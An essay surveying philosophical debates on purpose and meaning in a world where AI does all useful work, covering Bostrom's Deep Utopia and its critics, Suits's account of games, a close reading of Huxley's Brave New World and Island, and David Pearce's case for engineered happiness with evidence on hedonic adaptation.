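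In Bostrom's example, if A wants B's wishes satisfied, and B wants A to do something personally, then A has a real purpose that no machine can take over. Daniel's promise to Ruth adds an obligation that would survive in a plastic world, where people can edit their own minds and each other's. If Daniel edited himself to stop caring about Ruth's wishes, he would lose his reason under Bostrom's scheme, but he would still owe her a blanket because only she can release him from the promise. Secretly editing Ruth so that she no longer wanted the blanket would not free him either, because removing a wish does not fulfil it and he would have wronged her.

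Alexander finds some of this gimmicky. He imagines one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has someone to save. Bostrom admits that his abstract example with A and B is "a bit hokey", but says ordinary versions are common. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, mentions wedding speeches. A couple who ask a friend to speak may be disappointed if the friend has an AI write the speech, even a very good one.

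The wedding couple want their friend's words for a reason of their own, but the person who pledges to be sad wants the climb only to give the climber something to do. Once the climber realises this, she may feel like a child given a made-up chore to keep her busy. Purposes of this kind therefore work best when nobody creates them just to give someone a purpose. They are still real, but this limits how far anyone could plan for them.

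Nadia's case is similar. Bi suggested to Bostrom that most parents would refuse to hand over their role even to a machine that did every part of it better. Bostrom agreed that relationships are among the areas of life where purpose is more likely to survive. He thought replacing a parent with a perfect substitute might be a loss even if nobody noticed, because it would end an existing relationship. This is hard to reconcile with his remark about DIY parenting unless a slightly worse bedtime story can be worth having because one's mother reads it, and the boy's wish for her company counts as one of his interests.

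The reply fails for anyone who would prefer the machine's company. Bostrom suspects that today's preference for human friends may partly reflect how older people grew up.

Alexander also doubts that religion, one of the hardest things for a machine to take over, would survive much greater intelligence. If people worked out which religion was true, he writes, going to church might be no more meaningful than doing their taxes. Many believers would answer that they worship out of love or gratitude, and that certainty would give them more reason to do so. That reply works only if some religion turns out to be true. If atheism is true, people would have to fall back on family customs and the wishes of the dead.

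### Games, and two utopias

The Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he broke this down into four parts, which golf illustrates. Players have a goal that can be described without mentioning golf, which is to get a ball into a hole. They are allowed to use clubs to do this. The rules forbid easier means, such as carrying the ball. The players accept these rules because the rules make the game possible.

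Suits thought that in a utopia where machines met every need, playing games would be the only thing left to do. He defined games broadly. In his story, Striver grows bored and asks to build houses by hand, and Seeker wants to solve scientific problems that the machines solved long ago. Suits counts both as players. He then imagines such people deciding that a life of games is hardly worth living. They convince themselves that hand-built houses are better and that the old problems need solving again, and eventually they ban the machines. Anyone who hopes people will always prefer handmade things has to consider whether Striver is choosing freely or fooling himself.

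John Danaher, an Irish philosopher and lawyer, adopted Suits's idea in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He welcomed the end of jobs, arguing that "work is bad for most people most of the time", partly because employers have so much power over their workers and jobs take up so much of people's lives. He worried more about automation outside work, where it can cut the link between what people do and what happens. He considered two responses. In the cyborg utopia, people merge with machines to keep up with them. Danaher thought this might prolong the competition for work and leave people dependent on the technology inside them. In the virtual utopia, which he preferred, people stop trying to run the world and devote themselves to games and to worlds of their own design. By "virtual" he mainly meant that the stakes are low because the players have agreed to treat them as a game, rather than that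 a computer simulates the world. The players' skill, friendships and feelings are real.

Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could tell a weightlifter exactly how much he would lift in two years. If everyone had a robot body, the richest competitor would buy the best one and win. One possible reply is that, under Suits's definition, a game needs an obstacle but not an uncertain result. Many people run marathons even though they can predict their time to within a few minutes and have no chance of winning. Players could also agree not to look at the forecasts and to compete in standard bodies. This would help amateur runners more than professional leagues, which rely on suspense to attract paying spectators.

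Knell and Rüther (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, agree with Danaher that automation removes chances to achieve things, but reject game-like virtual worlds as the remedy. They think a life without paid work can still be meaningful enough in other ways. Harvey Lederman, a philosopher who has written about his own dread of automation, is more sympathetic to Suits. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2026), Lederman prefers the term "artificial projects", because Suits's definition of a game also covers the 1911 race to the South Pole, which few people would call a game.

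### Achievement when a machine could do it

The philosopher John Tasioulas (2024) describes achievement as using human powers to meet difficult challenges for a worthwhile end. A game can be very difficult, but its end is often trivial. Lifting a heavy bar overhead can take as much effort as lifting a fallen beam off a trapped neighbour, but only lifting the beam does anyone any good.

In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), Danaher and Nyholm argue that AI is already opening achievement gaps in workplaces, where work still produces something valuable but no person plays a crucial part in producing it. An engineer who used to design bridges may end up approving software's designs, which leaves her with less claim to the bridges even though they are as useful as before. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (2024), Lucas Scripter argues that workers need not lose overall,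 because automation can also create new chances for achievement at work. He thinks the worst cases, where people become subservient to AI, involve a loss of autonomy rather than achievement. If he is right, an employer could help the engineer more by giving her real authority over the software than by finding her something harder to do.

His hopeful cases depend on some useful work that people still do best, or at least do with machines. In a post-instrumental world, people would have no such work to move to, so the gap would appear everywhere at once.

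*All Play and No Work?* (2025) applies this concern to research and art, which people value for their own sake as well as for their results. If AI does this work more efficiently, people have less incentive to do it and may lose the skill. Even for those who carry on, the existence of the machines alone would reduce the meaning and value of their work. The paper argues that a utopia of games would not make up for this loss, and that the threat is a reason to slow the development of AI.

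Lederman replies that being first matters less than people think. If we learned that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life had gone worse, because what mattered was the suffering he relieved. This is a good argument against taking pride in being first, but it does not help a researcher in a solved world. Fleming's patients still needed him because the aliens had not shared their penicillin. If a machine had already cured them, he could have taken credit for neither the discovery nor its benefits. Lederman recognizes this and accepts that meeting other people's needs is good in itself, so no longer being able to do so would be a real loss. But he denies that this loss would outweigh everything gained, and he finds something narcissistic in regretting the end of disease because it leaves one with nobody to rescue.

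In *Self‑Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, Cordasco and Véliz (2025) object to two ways of holding AI back to protect meaningful jobs. They argue that if a government only kept existing machines out of certain jobs, the workers would know they owed their positions to the ban, and their self-esteem would suffer. They consider stopping AI development altogether unworkable, and think people would miss too many benefits. The argument about self-esteem is stronger, but it applies only where the machine already exists. In 1990 no computer could do a doctor's job, so doctors had no reason to feel they were employed out of charity. The main objection to slowing development is therefore that it would prolong illness and poverty that AI could have relieved sooner.

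Ties between people can restore part of what games leave out. Daniel's work on the blanket is difficult for him and serves an end that matters to Ruth, so it meets Tasioulas's description on a small scale. People in a solved world could still do worthwhile things for those who wanted their help in particular. But these ties can't replace an achievement like Fleming's, because nobody could save thousands of strangers by working hard.

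The losses would also fall unevenly. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, objects to the common answer that people who lose their work can find meaning in hobbies, family or clubs, because a person's past shapes what can be meaningful to them. A nurse with thirty years on the wards cannot simply exchange that life for choral singing, even if people who grew up with it find it rewarding. Scripter limits his argument to the transition, when many people have lost their work and many others still have theirs.

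Lederman illustrates what might happen afterwards with the Alpine valley his wife's family comes from, where each village had its own dialect, with separate words for boiled, dried and seasoned chestnuts. The young no longer speak these dialects. The old grieve for them, but they do not want to go back fifty years, to a time when they could not be sure of a meal. A generation that had never needed to work might miss it as little as the valley's children miss the dialects. They might still have lost something, since people seldom miss what they have never known.

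### Whether the gains make up for the loss

Bostrom's main argument is that life in utopia would be so good in other ways that it could make up for any shortage of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh these goods against each other, and without such an account nobody can tell whether the gains outweigh the loss. This objection can be partly answered, because some comparisons don't need a complete theory. Most people would give up a satisfying career to save their child from leukaemia without being able to say how many units of meaning a life is worth. But this example only supports ending disease, which could still leave people plenty of other work. It doesn't show that the further steps, to a post-instrumental and then a plastic world, are also improvements.

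Hammerton's other complaint is about meaning. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. People whose efforts are redundant could not do this. Bostrom answers that it may be enough to love and appreciate the good, which people would have more opportunity to do in utopia, and he builds a theory of meaning that allows it. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but says that Bostrom does not systematically defend it against its rivals. The best support for Bostrom's view is that most people already value lives of this kind. They would not call the life of a bedridden grandmother meaningless if she took joy in her family but could do nothing for them. Still, many would think her life had more meaning when she could also help, which Metz's theory explains by the value her help produced.

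Robin Hanson, an economist, doubts that the question matters much. In his review on Overcoming Bias, he calls it quite unlikely that creatures like us would stay rich, peaceful and in control of far more capable machines for long. He also thinks Bostrom wrote for people much like himself, left-leaning academics in rich Western countries, and says little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants. Bostrom could reply to the first point that people with roughly today's values may soon make decisions that are hard to reverse. He hopes an AI laboratory or government about to make such decisions would read the book first.

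Hanson's second point is harder to answer. Honouring ancestors is not a value held only by Western professors, and a solved world might have room for very large families, at least for a time. But a man who wants to conquer his neighbours can succeed only if they lose, unless they agree to treat it as a game. Another option in a plastic world would be to change what he wants. Whoever wrote the list of approved values could then make the population fit it. Arena Magazine's *A solved world* goes further than Hanson and calls a future in which humans keep their old biology and desires a fantasy, since anyone who lived to see such a world would want to change.

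Alexander was most disappointed that Bostrom includes several fables but no story set in utopia. After finishing the book, Alexander was not sure he could write one himself about people whose lives outsiders would recognise as happy and meaningful. Bostrom gave a partial answer in Big Think's *Philosopher Nick Bostrom's predictions on life in an AI utopia*. He said that war and murder make good stories, but the question is which future would be best to live in, and that may not be the one most worth watching. He is right about what makes a good plot, but Alexander was asking for lives he could recognise as worth living, and a quiet novel about a family can show such lives without war or murder.

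Alexander's favorite part of the book was a passing suggestion of zones where utopia would not apply. People could farm there knowing that they would go hungry if the crop failed, or climb a mountain where no machine would catch them. This would bring back real need, though only for those who chose it. Alexander asks what should happen when a climber falls into a crevasse and shouts that she has changed her mind. The residents would have to agree on a rule beforehand, and he suggests that such politics might give people something serious to do, a possibility Bostrom barely mentions. In a plastic world, people would also have to decide who may alter whose mind.

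## The warning of Brave New World: contentment as an instrument of rule

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), ten World Controllers decide who may alter whose mind. They took charge after the Nine Years' War, fought with poison gas and anthrax bombs. By 632 After Ford, counted from the first Model T, they have ended war, poverty and most illness. Nearly all of their two billion subjects like the way they live, which keeps the Controllers in power.

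Early Controllers tried force. They made everyone consume a fixed quantity of goods each year, but many people refused and went back to nature or to books. The regime machine-gunned eight hundred "Simple Lifers" at Golders Green in London and gassed two thousand "culture fans" in the British Museum. Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, tells a group of students that his predecessors then realized force was no good. They turned to slower but much surer methods, most of which act on people too young to object.

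### From the bottle to the islands

The State grows its citizens in bottles and sorts them into five castes, from Alphas, who run things, down to Epsilons, who do the dullest work. An Alpha or Beta egg produces one embryo, but technicians make the eggs of the three lower castes bud, so that one egg can yield up to ninety-six identical people, enough to staff a small factory. They also starve lower-caste embryos of oxygen, which stunts the brain first and then the skeleton. The brain damage removes abilities that might make a person restless in a dull job.

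Nurses then train the babies. In one scene they put eight-month-old Deltas in front of roses and picture books, wait until the children are happily touching them, and set off sirens and electric shocks. After two hundred such lessons the children will have lost their curiosity and will hate books and flowers for life. Books are dangerous because a Delta might read something that undid his training. Flowers are a problem because people can enjoy them for free. The State once taught the lower castes to love the countryside so that they would use transport to get there, but they consumed nothing else once they arrived. It now teaches them to hate the country but love country sports, which need elaborate equipment and so keep factories busy.

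The State teaches finer distinctions with words, which loudspeakers whisper to children as they sleep. The method failed when teachers tried it on facts. A boy could recite in the morning that the Nile is the longest river in Africa, but he burst into tears when asked which river was the longest, because he did not know. The method works for attitudes, which children don't have to understand. Beta children hear that Alphas have to work much harder, that Gammas are stupid and that they themselves are lucky to be Betas. They hear it 120 times a session, three sessions a week, for thirty months, or about 47,000 times in all. Lenina Crowne, a young woman who vaccinates embryos, later flies over a crowd of factory workers and remarks that she is glad she isn't a Gamma. Sleep-teaching has left her unable to judge her own position independently, so her gladness, an extreme case of adaptive preference,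 is poor evidence that the position is good.

Nobody in the World State has parents, and the word "mother" is an obscenity. Mond explains why by comparing feeling to water in a pipe. Pierced once, the pipe shoots out a strong jet, but pierced twenty times, it produces twenty feeble fountains. He wants feeling spread thinly instead of concentrated on a mother, husband or lover, and abolishing the family helps ensure that nobody has a person they could not bear to lose.

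Compulsory promiscuity does the same for lovers. When Lenina admits she has seen only one man for four months, her friend Fanny is shocked and tells her to make an effort. Easy sex also spares people from waiting. Mond asks the students whether any of them has ever had to wait long for something he wanted. One recalls waiting nearly four weeks for a girl and says it felt horrible.

Consumption is a duty too. The whispering voices repeat that "ending is better than mending", and the Controllers approve a new game only if it needs at least as much apparatus as the most complicated existing game. Thrift disappears, along with idle afternoons that cost nothing and in which people might think.

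Anyone who is still unhappy can take the State's drug, soma. Half a gramme gives a half-holiday from reality, with no headache afterwards. It removes even distress that a person has good reason to feel. Bernard Marx, a lonely Alpha, overhears two men discussing Lenina as if she were a piece of meat. One of them notices that he looks glum and offers him a tablet. The tablet would have ended Bernard's anger without changing how the men talked about her.

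A few clever people stay discontented anyway. Bernard's friend Helmholtz Watson writes slogans for the government and feels he has something more important to say, though he does not know what. The State sends such people to islands, away from anyone they might unsettle. Mond calls exile a reward because, he says, the islands hold the most interesting men and women in the world. He supposes that without so many islands, he would have to put all the exiles in the lethal chamber.

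### Why the World State keeps people at work

The World State is rich, but it is not a post-work society. In chapter sixteen, Mond explains that the lower castes work seven and a half hours a day, although cutting this to three or four would be technically simple. The Controllers hold back thousands of labour-saving plans from the Inventions Office. They could synthesise all food, but they keep a third of the population on the land because farming takes longer than synthesising food. Some of the work is barely needed. In an earlier scene, a loudspeaker tells an Epsilon lift operator to go down to floor eighteen, and he shuts the gates and presses a button. Engineers who could build that loudspeaker could presumably have automated the lift.

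Mond's evidence against shorter hours comes from Ireland. More than a century and a half earlier, the Controllers put the whole country on a four-hour day. This caused unrest, and people took much more of the drug soma. Mond concludes that they disliked their three and a half extra hours so much that they took it to escape them. The four-hour day is close to the three-hour shifts that Keynes, who also feared idleness, had suggested two years before the novel came out.

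The Irish trial is a poor test of leisure. The workers had no families to go home to, and the State had bred them for simple tasks and brought them up in crowds. Free time may have gone badly for them because of how the State had raised them. Mond also doesn't say what the unrest was about. If people with free afternoons had begun asking for changes, he would have had a reason to restore the long day even if they were happier without it.

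Mond tells his visitors that the Controllers have to think of stability as well as the workers' happiness, and that every change threatens stability. If the workers learned to enjoy their free time, shorter hours would make them happier, but the Controllers would still reject the change because they fear instability.

Advanced AI would make a policy like Mond's more artificial, because no job would need a person. A government with his aims would have to invent pointless work for everyone or fill their days another way, and it might rely more on drugs, games and screens.

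### Mond's defence

Mond begins his argument in his talk to the students and finishes it in his study with John, whom everyone calls the Savage. John's mother came from the World State, but he grew up on a reservation in New Mexico among people who still worship gods and grow old, and he got most of his education from Shakespeare. Mond's argument has four premises.

1. People need a stable society, because instability brings war, and because half the population would starve if the machines stopped.
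2. A society is stable only if its members are content with the places they have.
3. People stay content only if they never want what they can't get, so they must do without things that stir up such wants, including tragedy, free scientific research and religion.
4. Contentment and safety are worth more than what people give up for them.

The memory of war makes the first premise persuasive. Mond asks what the point of truth or beauty is "when the anthrax bombs are popping all around you". But he compares the World State only with collapse. Many real countries have gone for generations without civil war while their citizens married, worshipped, published research and watched *Othello*. Frightened people may also accept far more control than peace requires. Mond says that after the war people were ready to have even their appetites controlled.

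Mond bases the second premise on an experiment in Cyprus. In the year 473 After Ford, the Controllers cleared the island, settled it with twenty-two thousand Alphas, gave them all the farm and factory equipment, and left them to manage their own affairs. The Alphas schemed to get better jobs or to keep the good ones they had, and factory workers went on strike. Within six years they were fighting a civil war, and when nineteen thousand of them were dead, the survivors asked the Controllers to take the island back. Mond concludes that most of a population should be people for whom dull work is no sacrifice. He compares the ideal society to an iceberg, with eight-ninths below the water line, and says that those below are happier than those above.

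The experiment shows less than Mond claims. The State had bred and conditioned these settlers for Alpha work, and Mond himself says that an Alpha would go mad doing an Epsilon's job. The Controllers sent out twenty-two thousand people who expected the best jobs, and many of them got the worst. People without such conditioning often take turns at unpleasant chores, or do them for higher pay. Mond also doesn't mention giving the settlers any of the labour-saving plans in the Inventions Office, which could have removed much of the work they were fighting over. Better machines would not have ended every quarrel, because high-grade posts carry authority, which stays scarce however much the machines produce.

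Mond defends the third premise separately for art, science and religion. He argues that nobody can write a tragedy like *Othello* in a stable society, and that his subjects could not understand one. Helmholtz seems to prove him right, because he admires the words of *Romeo and Juliet* but laughs at the story when John reads it to him. Yet people living in peace today enjoy *Othello*. Understanding the play requires having loved someone and feared losing them. The State took that experience away when it abolished families and couples, and it could have kept the peace without doing so.

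Mond was a good physicist, and his superiors made him choose between exile to an island, where he could continue his research, and a path to becoming a Controller. He thinks science gave the World State its stability and could also destroy it, so he allows research only on the most immediate problems. Anyone who worries about engineered viruses or AI will see some force in this. But Mond restricts more than dangerous research, since he also holds back farm machinery, and the danger doesn't justify that.

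In chapter 17, Mond reads aloud from Cardinal Newman and the French philosopher Maine de Biran, who thought that people turn to God as age takes away their independence and pleasures. Citizens of the World State stay youthful and amused until they die, so Mond reasons that religion has no losses to console them for. He calls soma "Christianity without tears" because it supplies the patience and good temper that believers used to acquire through years of effort. His reasoning works if religion exists only to console people, but John answers that God is also a reason for courage and self-denial. Mond replies that a well-organised society needs no heroes.

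John and Mond disagree about whether contentment is worth what the citizens give up for it. John suggests that the citizens' pleasures have degraded them, and Mond asks what position they were degraded from. By the World State's standards, a happy and hard-working consumer is perfect, and only someone who applies a different standard could find fault with him. Mond says people must stick to one set of postulates, just as they can't play one game by the rules of another. His reply is hard to answer because any criticism of a contented citizen seems to assume a standard that the citizen doesn't share. John responds, quoting Shakespeare, that a thing's value does not depend only on someone's wanting it. An objective-list theorist would agree, but John gives no argument for the claim.

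But Mond does not stick to one set of postulates himself. He agrees that *Othello* is better than the "feelies", the films with added touch that have replaced it. He almost envies Helmholtz his exile, sometimes regrets giving up science, and keeps a Bible in his safe. None of this would make sense if he thought a cheerful consumer had everything worth having. Mond evidently believes that his subjects have lost something valuable and that the loss was worth it, and he has made that judgement on their behalf.

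### The right to be unhappy

John tells Mond that he wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin rather than comfort. Mond replies that John is claiming the right to be unhappy. Mond lists what goes with it, including cancer, hunger, typhoid and unspeakable pain, and after a long silence John claims them all.

John concedes too much by accepting Mond's whole list. Doctors can prevent typhoid without conditioning anybody, so he could have asked for both poetry and a vaccine. Instead, he lets Mond present comfort with control and freedom with disease as the only two choices. John's own life also gives little reason to adopt his values. He abuses and threatens Lenina when she tries to sleep with him, and later goes to live alone and whips himself. Crowds come to watch, the whipping turns into an orgy, and he hangs himself.

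John has a better point when he complains that nothing in the World State requires enough sacrifice. Mond agrees that people need excitement, and the State requires everyone to have a monthly treatment called Violent Passion Surrogate, which floods the body with adrenaline. Mond says it has all the invigorating effects of murdering Desdemona and none of the inconveniences. John replies that he likes the inconveniences. The treatment reproduces the feeling of danger, but a person shows courage by facing a real threat for the sake of something, and adrenaline cannot supply the threat or the reason for facing it.

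John also asks for these things only for himself. Mond shrugs and tells him he is welcome to them, but refuses to let him go with his friends because he wants to continue the experiment. Mond also sends Bernard to an island, although Bernard begs to stay. This objection stands however foolish John's own choices are, because it concerns who gets to choose.

Vince Gilligan's television series *Pluribus* (2025) is a useful comparison because it has no Controller. A virus joins almost everyone on Earth into a single contented mind, and a bad-tempered novelist who is immune wants the old world back. The joined people are peaceful and eager to please her, so she cannot accuse them of cruelty and, like John, has to explain what is wrong with a happiness that nobody asked for.

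### Huxley's sympathy for the Controllers

John Farrell's *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness* (2023), a work of literary scholarship, shows that Huxley agreed with Mond about a good deal, so the novel is not a simple attack on him. In his essays from the time, Huxley feared that population growth, especially among the lower classes, was degrading the human species, and he favoured eugenics to stop it. He thought the equality of men so plainly untrue that only an elaborate system of humbug could make anyone believe in it. In "Science and Civilization" he allowed that dictatorship and scientific propaganda might be the only way to save humanity from anarchy. Farrell concludes that Huxley thought all the central features of the World State, apart from its machinery, might be necessary to keep civilisation from collapsing. Huxley welcomed eugenics if it improved people, accepted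 elite control as a necessary evil, and felt real disgust only at the propaganda, because it pandered to the masses.

Huxley's main concern was who would be in charge. He thought a humanist ruler would use science to produce the best possible people and give them as much liberty as possible, while an economist ruler would want the most customers with the fewest different tastes. The World State has the second kind of ruler.

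Mond is the best evidence that the distinction does not protect anyone. He loves Shakespeare and physics, understands exactly what his subjects are missing, and still runs the economist's state. People who had accepted a humanist dictator would have no way to remove him if he came to the same conclusions. Any plan that relies on the good intentions of whoever controls the machines has the same problem.

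Huxley doubted ordinary people, but he was hard on his rebels too. Lenina's only dissent is that she likes to keep seeing the same man. Bernard resents the system mainly because he is eight centimetres too short for his caste, and he boasts as soon as he feels important. The manuscripts show that Huxley made both Bernard and John less admirable as he revised, which left only Helmholtz with his dignity intact. Farrell therefore reads the meeting in Mond's study as a standoff between administered happiness and human dignity. David Pearce, who defends engineered happiness, thinks the novel treats it unfairly, but the novel is at least as hard on the characters who refuse that happiness.

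### What Huxley changed later

In a 1946 foreword, Huxley wrote that the novel's most serious defect was that it gave John only two choices, an insane life in utopia or a primitive life in a village. In 1931 he had found it amusing to suppose there were no others. He would now add a community of exiles living within the reservation. They would have a decentralised economy and cooperative politics, and would use science to serve people instead of adapting people to science. They would put happiness second to what he called man's Final End, a mystical knowledge of the divine.

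Farrell thinks the original impasse did more justice to the problem than any such solution. That may be true of the novel as literature, but the third option corrects John's mistake by letting people have both freedom and modern medicine, a combination Mond had persuaded him was impossible.

The foreword also describes a new kind of tyranny. Huxley wrote that the most efficient totalitarian state would not need to coerce its subjects, "because they love their servitude". Rulers would first have to guarantee economic security. They would then need better techniques of suggestion, a science of human differences to put each person in the right job, a drug less harmful and more pleasant than gin or heroin, and in the long run a system of eugenics. He had set the novel six hundred years in the future, but now thought the horror could arrive within a century, by 2046.

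By the time of *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), Huxley had set aside the novel's bottle-grown babies and expected people to go on having unplanned babies for a long time. He put more weight on rewards, because research on animals and people had convinced him that rewarding good behaviour controls people better than punishing bad behaviour. He therefore thought a tyranny of pleasure more likely than the one in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, as he had already told Orwell in a letter of 1949. Huxley described the soma habit as "a political institution" rather than a private vice. The daily ration protected the Controllers against unrest and made people more open to propaganda.

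Huxley thought a dictator would probably not need to force anyone to take such a drug, only to make it available. He pointed out that American doctors were writing prescriptions for tranquillisers at a rate of forty-eight million a year. This shows that people will take calming drugs voluntarily, but not that the drugs make them obedient, and many Americans took part in protests over the following decade.

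In a passage that The Marginalian (2014) quotes, Huxley wrote that the dictatorships of tomorrow would take away people's freedom and give them a happiness that was "none the less real" for being chemical. He objected that people might be unable to have both this happiness and liberty. A hedonist who accepts his account of the drug would still need a reason to care about liberty for its own sake, or evidence that losing it makes people unhappy in the end.

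Huxley gave a drug the opposite role in his last novel, *Island* (1962). The book begins when Will Farnaby, an English journalist, wakes up injured on the forbidden island of Pala and hears a mynah bird calling "Attention" and "Here and now, boys". A girl explains that people forget to pay attention to what is happening, so the birds remind them. According to a passage in Daily Philosophy's *Aldous Huxley's "Island"*, a former ruler had the idea, and at least a thousand of the birds now fly about.

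Pala's mynah birds are oddly similar to the World State's loudspeakers, since both repeat a few words to people from childhood on. But the loudspeakers play lessons to sleeping children about what to think of Gammas, while the birds' calls remind people who are awake to look around. Those people can draw their own conclusions from what they see, and might even notice something wrong with Pala.

The islanders also take moksha-medicine, made from a yellow mushroom. The MIT Press Reader's *When Aldous Huxley Opened the Doors of Perception* suggests that it could be seen as the mirror image of soma, and The Quietus' *The Yoga Of Love* contrasts soma's escape from reality with the enlightened awareness that moksha is meant to bring. The scholarly article *Where East Meets West in Harmony* (2014) notes that the islanders compare the drug with prayer and fasting, which prepare a person for insight,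 and tell those who take it that they must decide whether to use the opportunity. Soma requires nothing of the person taking it, so if Bernard had swallowed the tablet, his anger would have gone without his having to understand it. A Palanese in his place would presumably still have to work out why he was angry and what to do about it.

The difference between moksha and soma therefore depends at least as much on how a society uses a drug as on its chemistry. Palanese children take moksha in ceremonies that their elders run, and any insight they have there could simply confirm what the elders had already taught. Moksha would become another soma if people could not refuse it, or if it reliably left them pleased with whoever was in charge. In 1958 Huxley expected new drugs both to enslave people and to free them.

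Some of Huxley's older views survived in *Island*. The Palanese use modern knowledge to pursue their aim of becoming "fully human beings" by realising their potential, an aim *Fully Human Being* (2019) describes. But they also set out to produce strong, healthy people, and an article in The Quietus expresses unease that the novel treats this as harmless.

Pala does not last. According to NYU's summary of the plot, its young heir, Murugan, dislikes his people's sexual freedom, drug use and lack of ambition, and conspires with Colonel Dipa of neighbouring Rendang. At the end Rendang's army invades, and the islanders, though they have learned to pay attention, have no way to stop it. Murugan becomes king of the combined country, with Dipa as his prime minister.

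## The defence of engineered happiness

The islanders of Pala try to live better through attention, ceremony and an occasional drug. The British philosopher David Pearce thinks that such efforts and political reform have limited effect, because the human brain keeps returning mood to a level that depends heavily on genes. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) proposed changing the brain instead. He wants to abolish suffering in every creature that can feel, including animals, first with better drugs and eventually by rewriting genes. He and Nick Bostrom helped set up the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. He was still defending the proposal in a 2025 interview with Ludwig Raal.

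In *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017), a collection of his essays, Pearce claims that even unlimited wealth and eternal youth would leave people about as happy, on average, as hunter-gatherers were. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* reports that he sides with John Stuart Mill, who asked himself in his early twenties whether achieving all his political aims would make him happy, and answered no.

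### Agony, gradients and genes

Pearce's moral argument starts from extreme pain. Someone whose hand is on a hot stove needs no theory to know that the agony has to stop. Nothing makes that person's pain matter more than anyone else's, so Pearce concludes that agony is wrong wherever it happens. For most of history people could do little about it, but he argues that once biotechnology can remove it, they become responsible for any agony they allow to continue.

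This is a strong case for ending agony and severe depression. Pearce also wants to end boredom, homesickness and mild regret, but the case there is weaker because they are less urgent.

He considers three methods. The crudest is wireheading, in which electrodes stimulate the brain's reward circuits. He rejects it, at least for now, because people in uniform bliss would not want to raise children and would stop responding to events around them.

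Drugs could be a better source of happiness if they acted slowly. Nicotine is addictive partly because its reward comes about seven seconds after inhaling, and Pearce suggests that crack cocaine would do far less harm if its rush were delayed by ten days. He is encouraged by iproniazid, a tuberculosis drug that made many patients unusually cheerful in the early 1950s. However, this effect was observed on a ward rather than in a controlled trial, and he concedes that most antidepressants only modestly outperform a placebo.

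In the long term, he hopes that parents will choose their children's genes. He points to people whom psychiatrists call hyperthymic, who are nearly always very happy without being manic. In an informal poll, he asked people to pick a future child's usual mood on a scale from −10 (chronic severe depression) to +10 (lifelong bliss). The average choice was +7 or +8. If those happy children then chose for their own children, the usual mood could keep rising.

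Pearce wants "gradients of bliss", in which some moments feel better than others but none feels bad. People learn and act by noticing differences, he argues, so the whole scale can move up without making them stupid or passive. Someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven could still prefer Mozart. A higher set-point is supposed to leave people's aims alone, whereas Marta's treatment, in the earlier example, removed her wish for a real friend. People would also stay in the real world, unlike in Nozick's experience machine.

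Engineered happiness could improve everyone's mood, even where abundance cannot give everyone what they want. However rich everyone becomes, supporters of Manchester United and Manchester City cannot both see their team win the league, and most of the families who want a house on the lake will go without. A desire theorist would add that, even in a better mood, these people would still lack what they wanted.

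### Why Pearce thinks the World State is a poor example

Pearce wrote an essay on *Brave New World* in 2000 because he thought people routinely used the novel's title to dismiss any plan for chemical happiness. He argues that happiness requires few of the things readers hate about the World State, such as stunted embryos, electric shocks for babies and a ban on history.

Pearce also thinks soma is a bad drug. It resembles a tranquilliser and gives its users no insight or new sympathy for anyone. Bernard stays discontented despite it, and John's mother, Linda, takes up to twenty grammes a day and dies of an overdose. Citizens evidently still feel gloomy, since they need a tablet to stop. In his view, the State has moved its people's set-point but "flattened" the scale at both ends, so they lose delight along with despair.

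The philosopher Mark Walker makes a similar argument in *What is Living and What is Dead in Brave New World* (2013). He says readers must set aside extraneous elements, such as the stunting of embryos and the indoctrination, before treating the novel as an objection to happiness pills. The case that remains might be a healthy, educated woman who freely takes a pill that makes her more cheerful and no less perceptive, and it is hard to say what she has done wrong.

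Pearce and Walker are right that the novel doesn't show her happiness to be bad. But Huxley is also writing about how rulers keep power, and the stunting and conditioning are central to that. A drug that made workers more perceptive would be no use to the Controllers, so whether a society got soma or something like Pearce's drug would depend on who ordered it.

### What circumstances and genes do to mood

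reductholism's *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce's Abolitionist Project* separates two ideas behind Pearce's doubts about wealth. The hedonic treadmill is the process by which the effect of good or bad fortune wears off, and the set-point is the level to which mood tends to return. Pearce plans to raise the set-point and leave that process in place.

He writes that six months after an accident that causes quadriplegia, people are typically no less happy than before. The most famous study of the subject doesn't support this. In 1978 Philip Brickman and two colleagues questioned 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group of 22. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0, the comparison group at 3.8 and the accident victims at 3.0. The winners' lead was too small to mean much, but the accident victims were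 clearly less happy. The study was small, and nobody had measured the participants' happiness beforehand.

Later researchers followed the same people over many years. Richard Lucas (2007) used annual surveys covering 679 Germans and 272 Britons before and after they became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.3 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered little. In Sweden, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2020) found that people who had won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, though the effect on their happiness was smaller. People adapt to many things, but often only partly, so abundance could raise life satisfaction permanently, contrary to Pearce's claim, even if it had less effect on everyday mood.

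The evidence is stronger for his claim that people inherit part of their temperament. David Lykken and Auke Tellegen (1996), whom he cites, compared identical twins with fraternal twins, who share only about half of the genes that vary between people. They attributed 44 to 52 per cent of the differences in well-being to genes, and about 80 per cent of the differences that stayed stable over the years. Many twin studies have since found a substantial inherited share, though often a smaller one. Meike Bartels (2015) estimated it at 36 per cent in a meta-analysis.

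Such figures describe why people in one population differ from one another. They don't set a ceiling, though Pearce assumes they do. Height is about 80 per cent heritable, yet the average height of South Korean women rose by some 20 centimetres over a century as living conditions improved.

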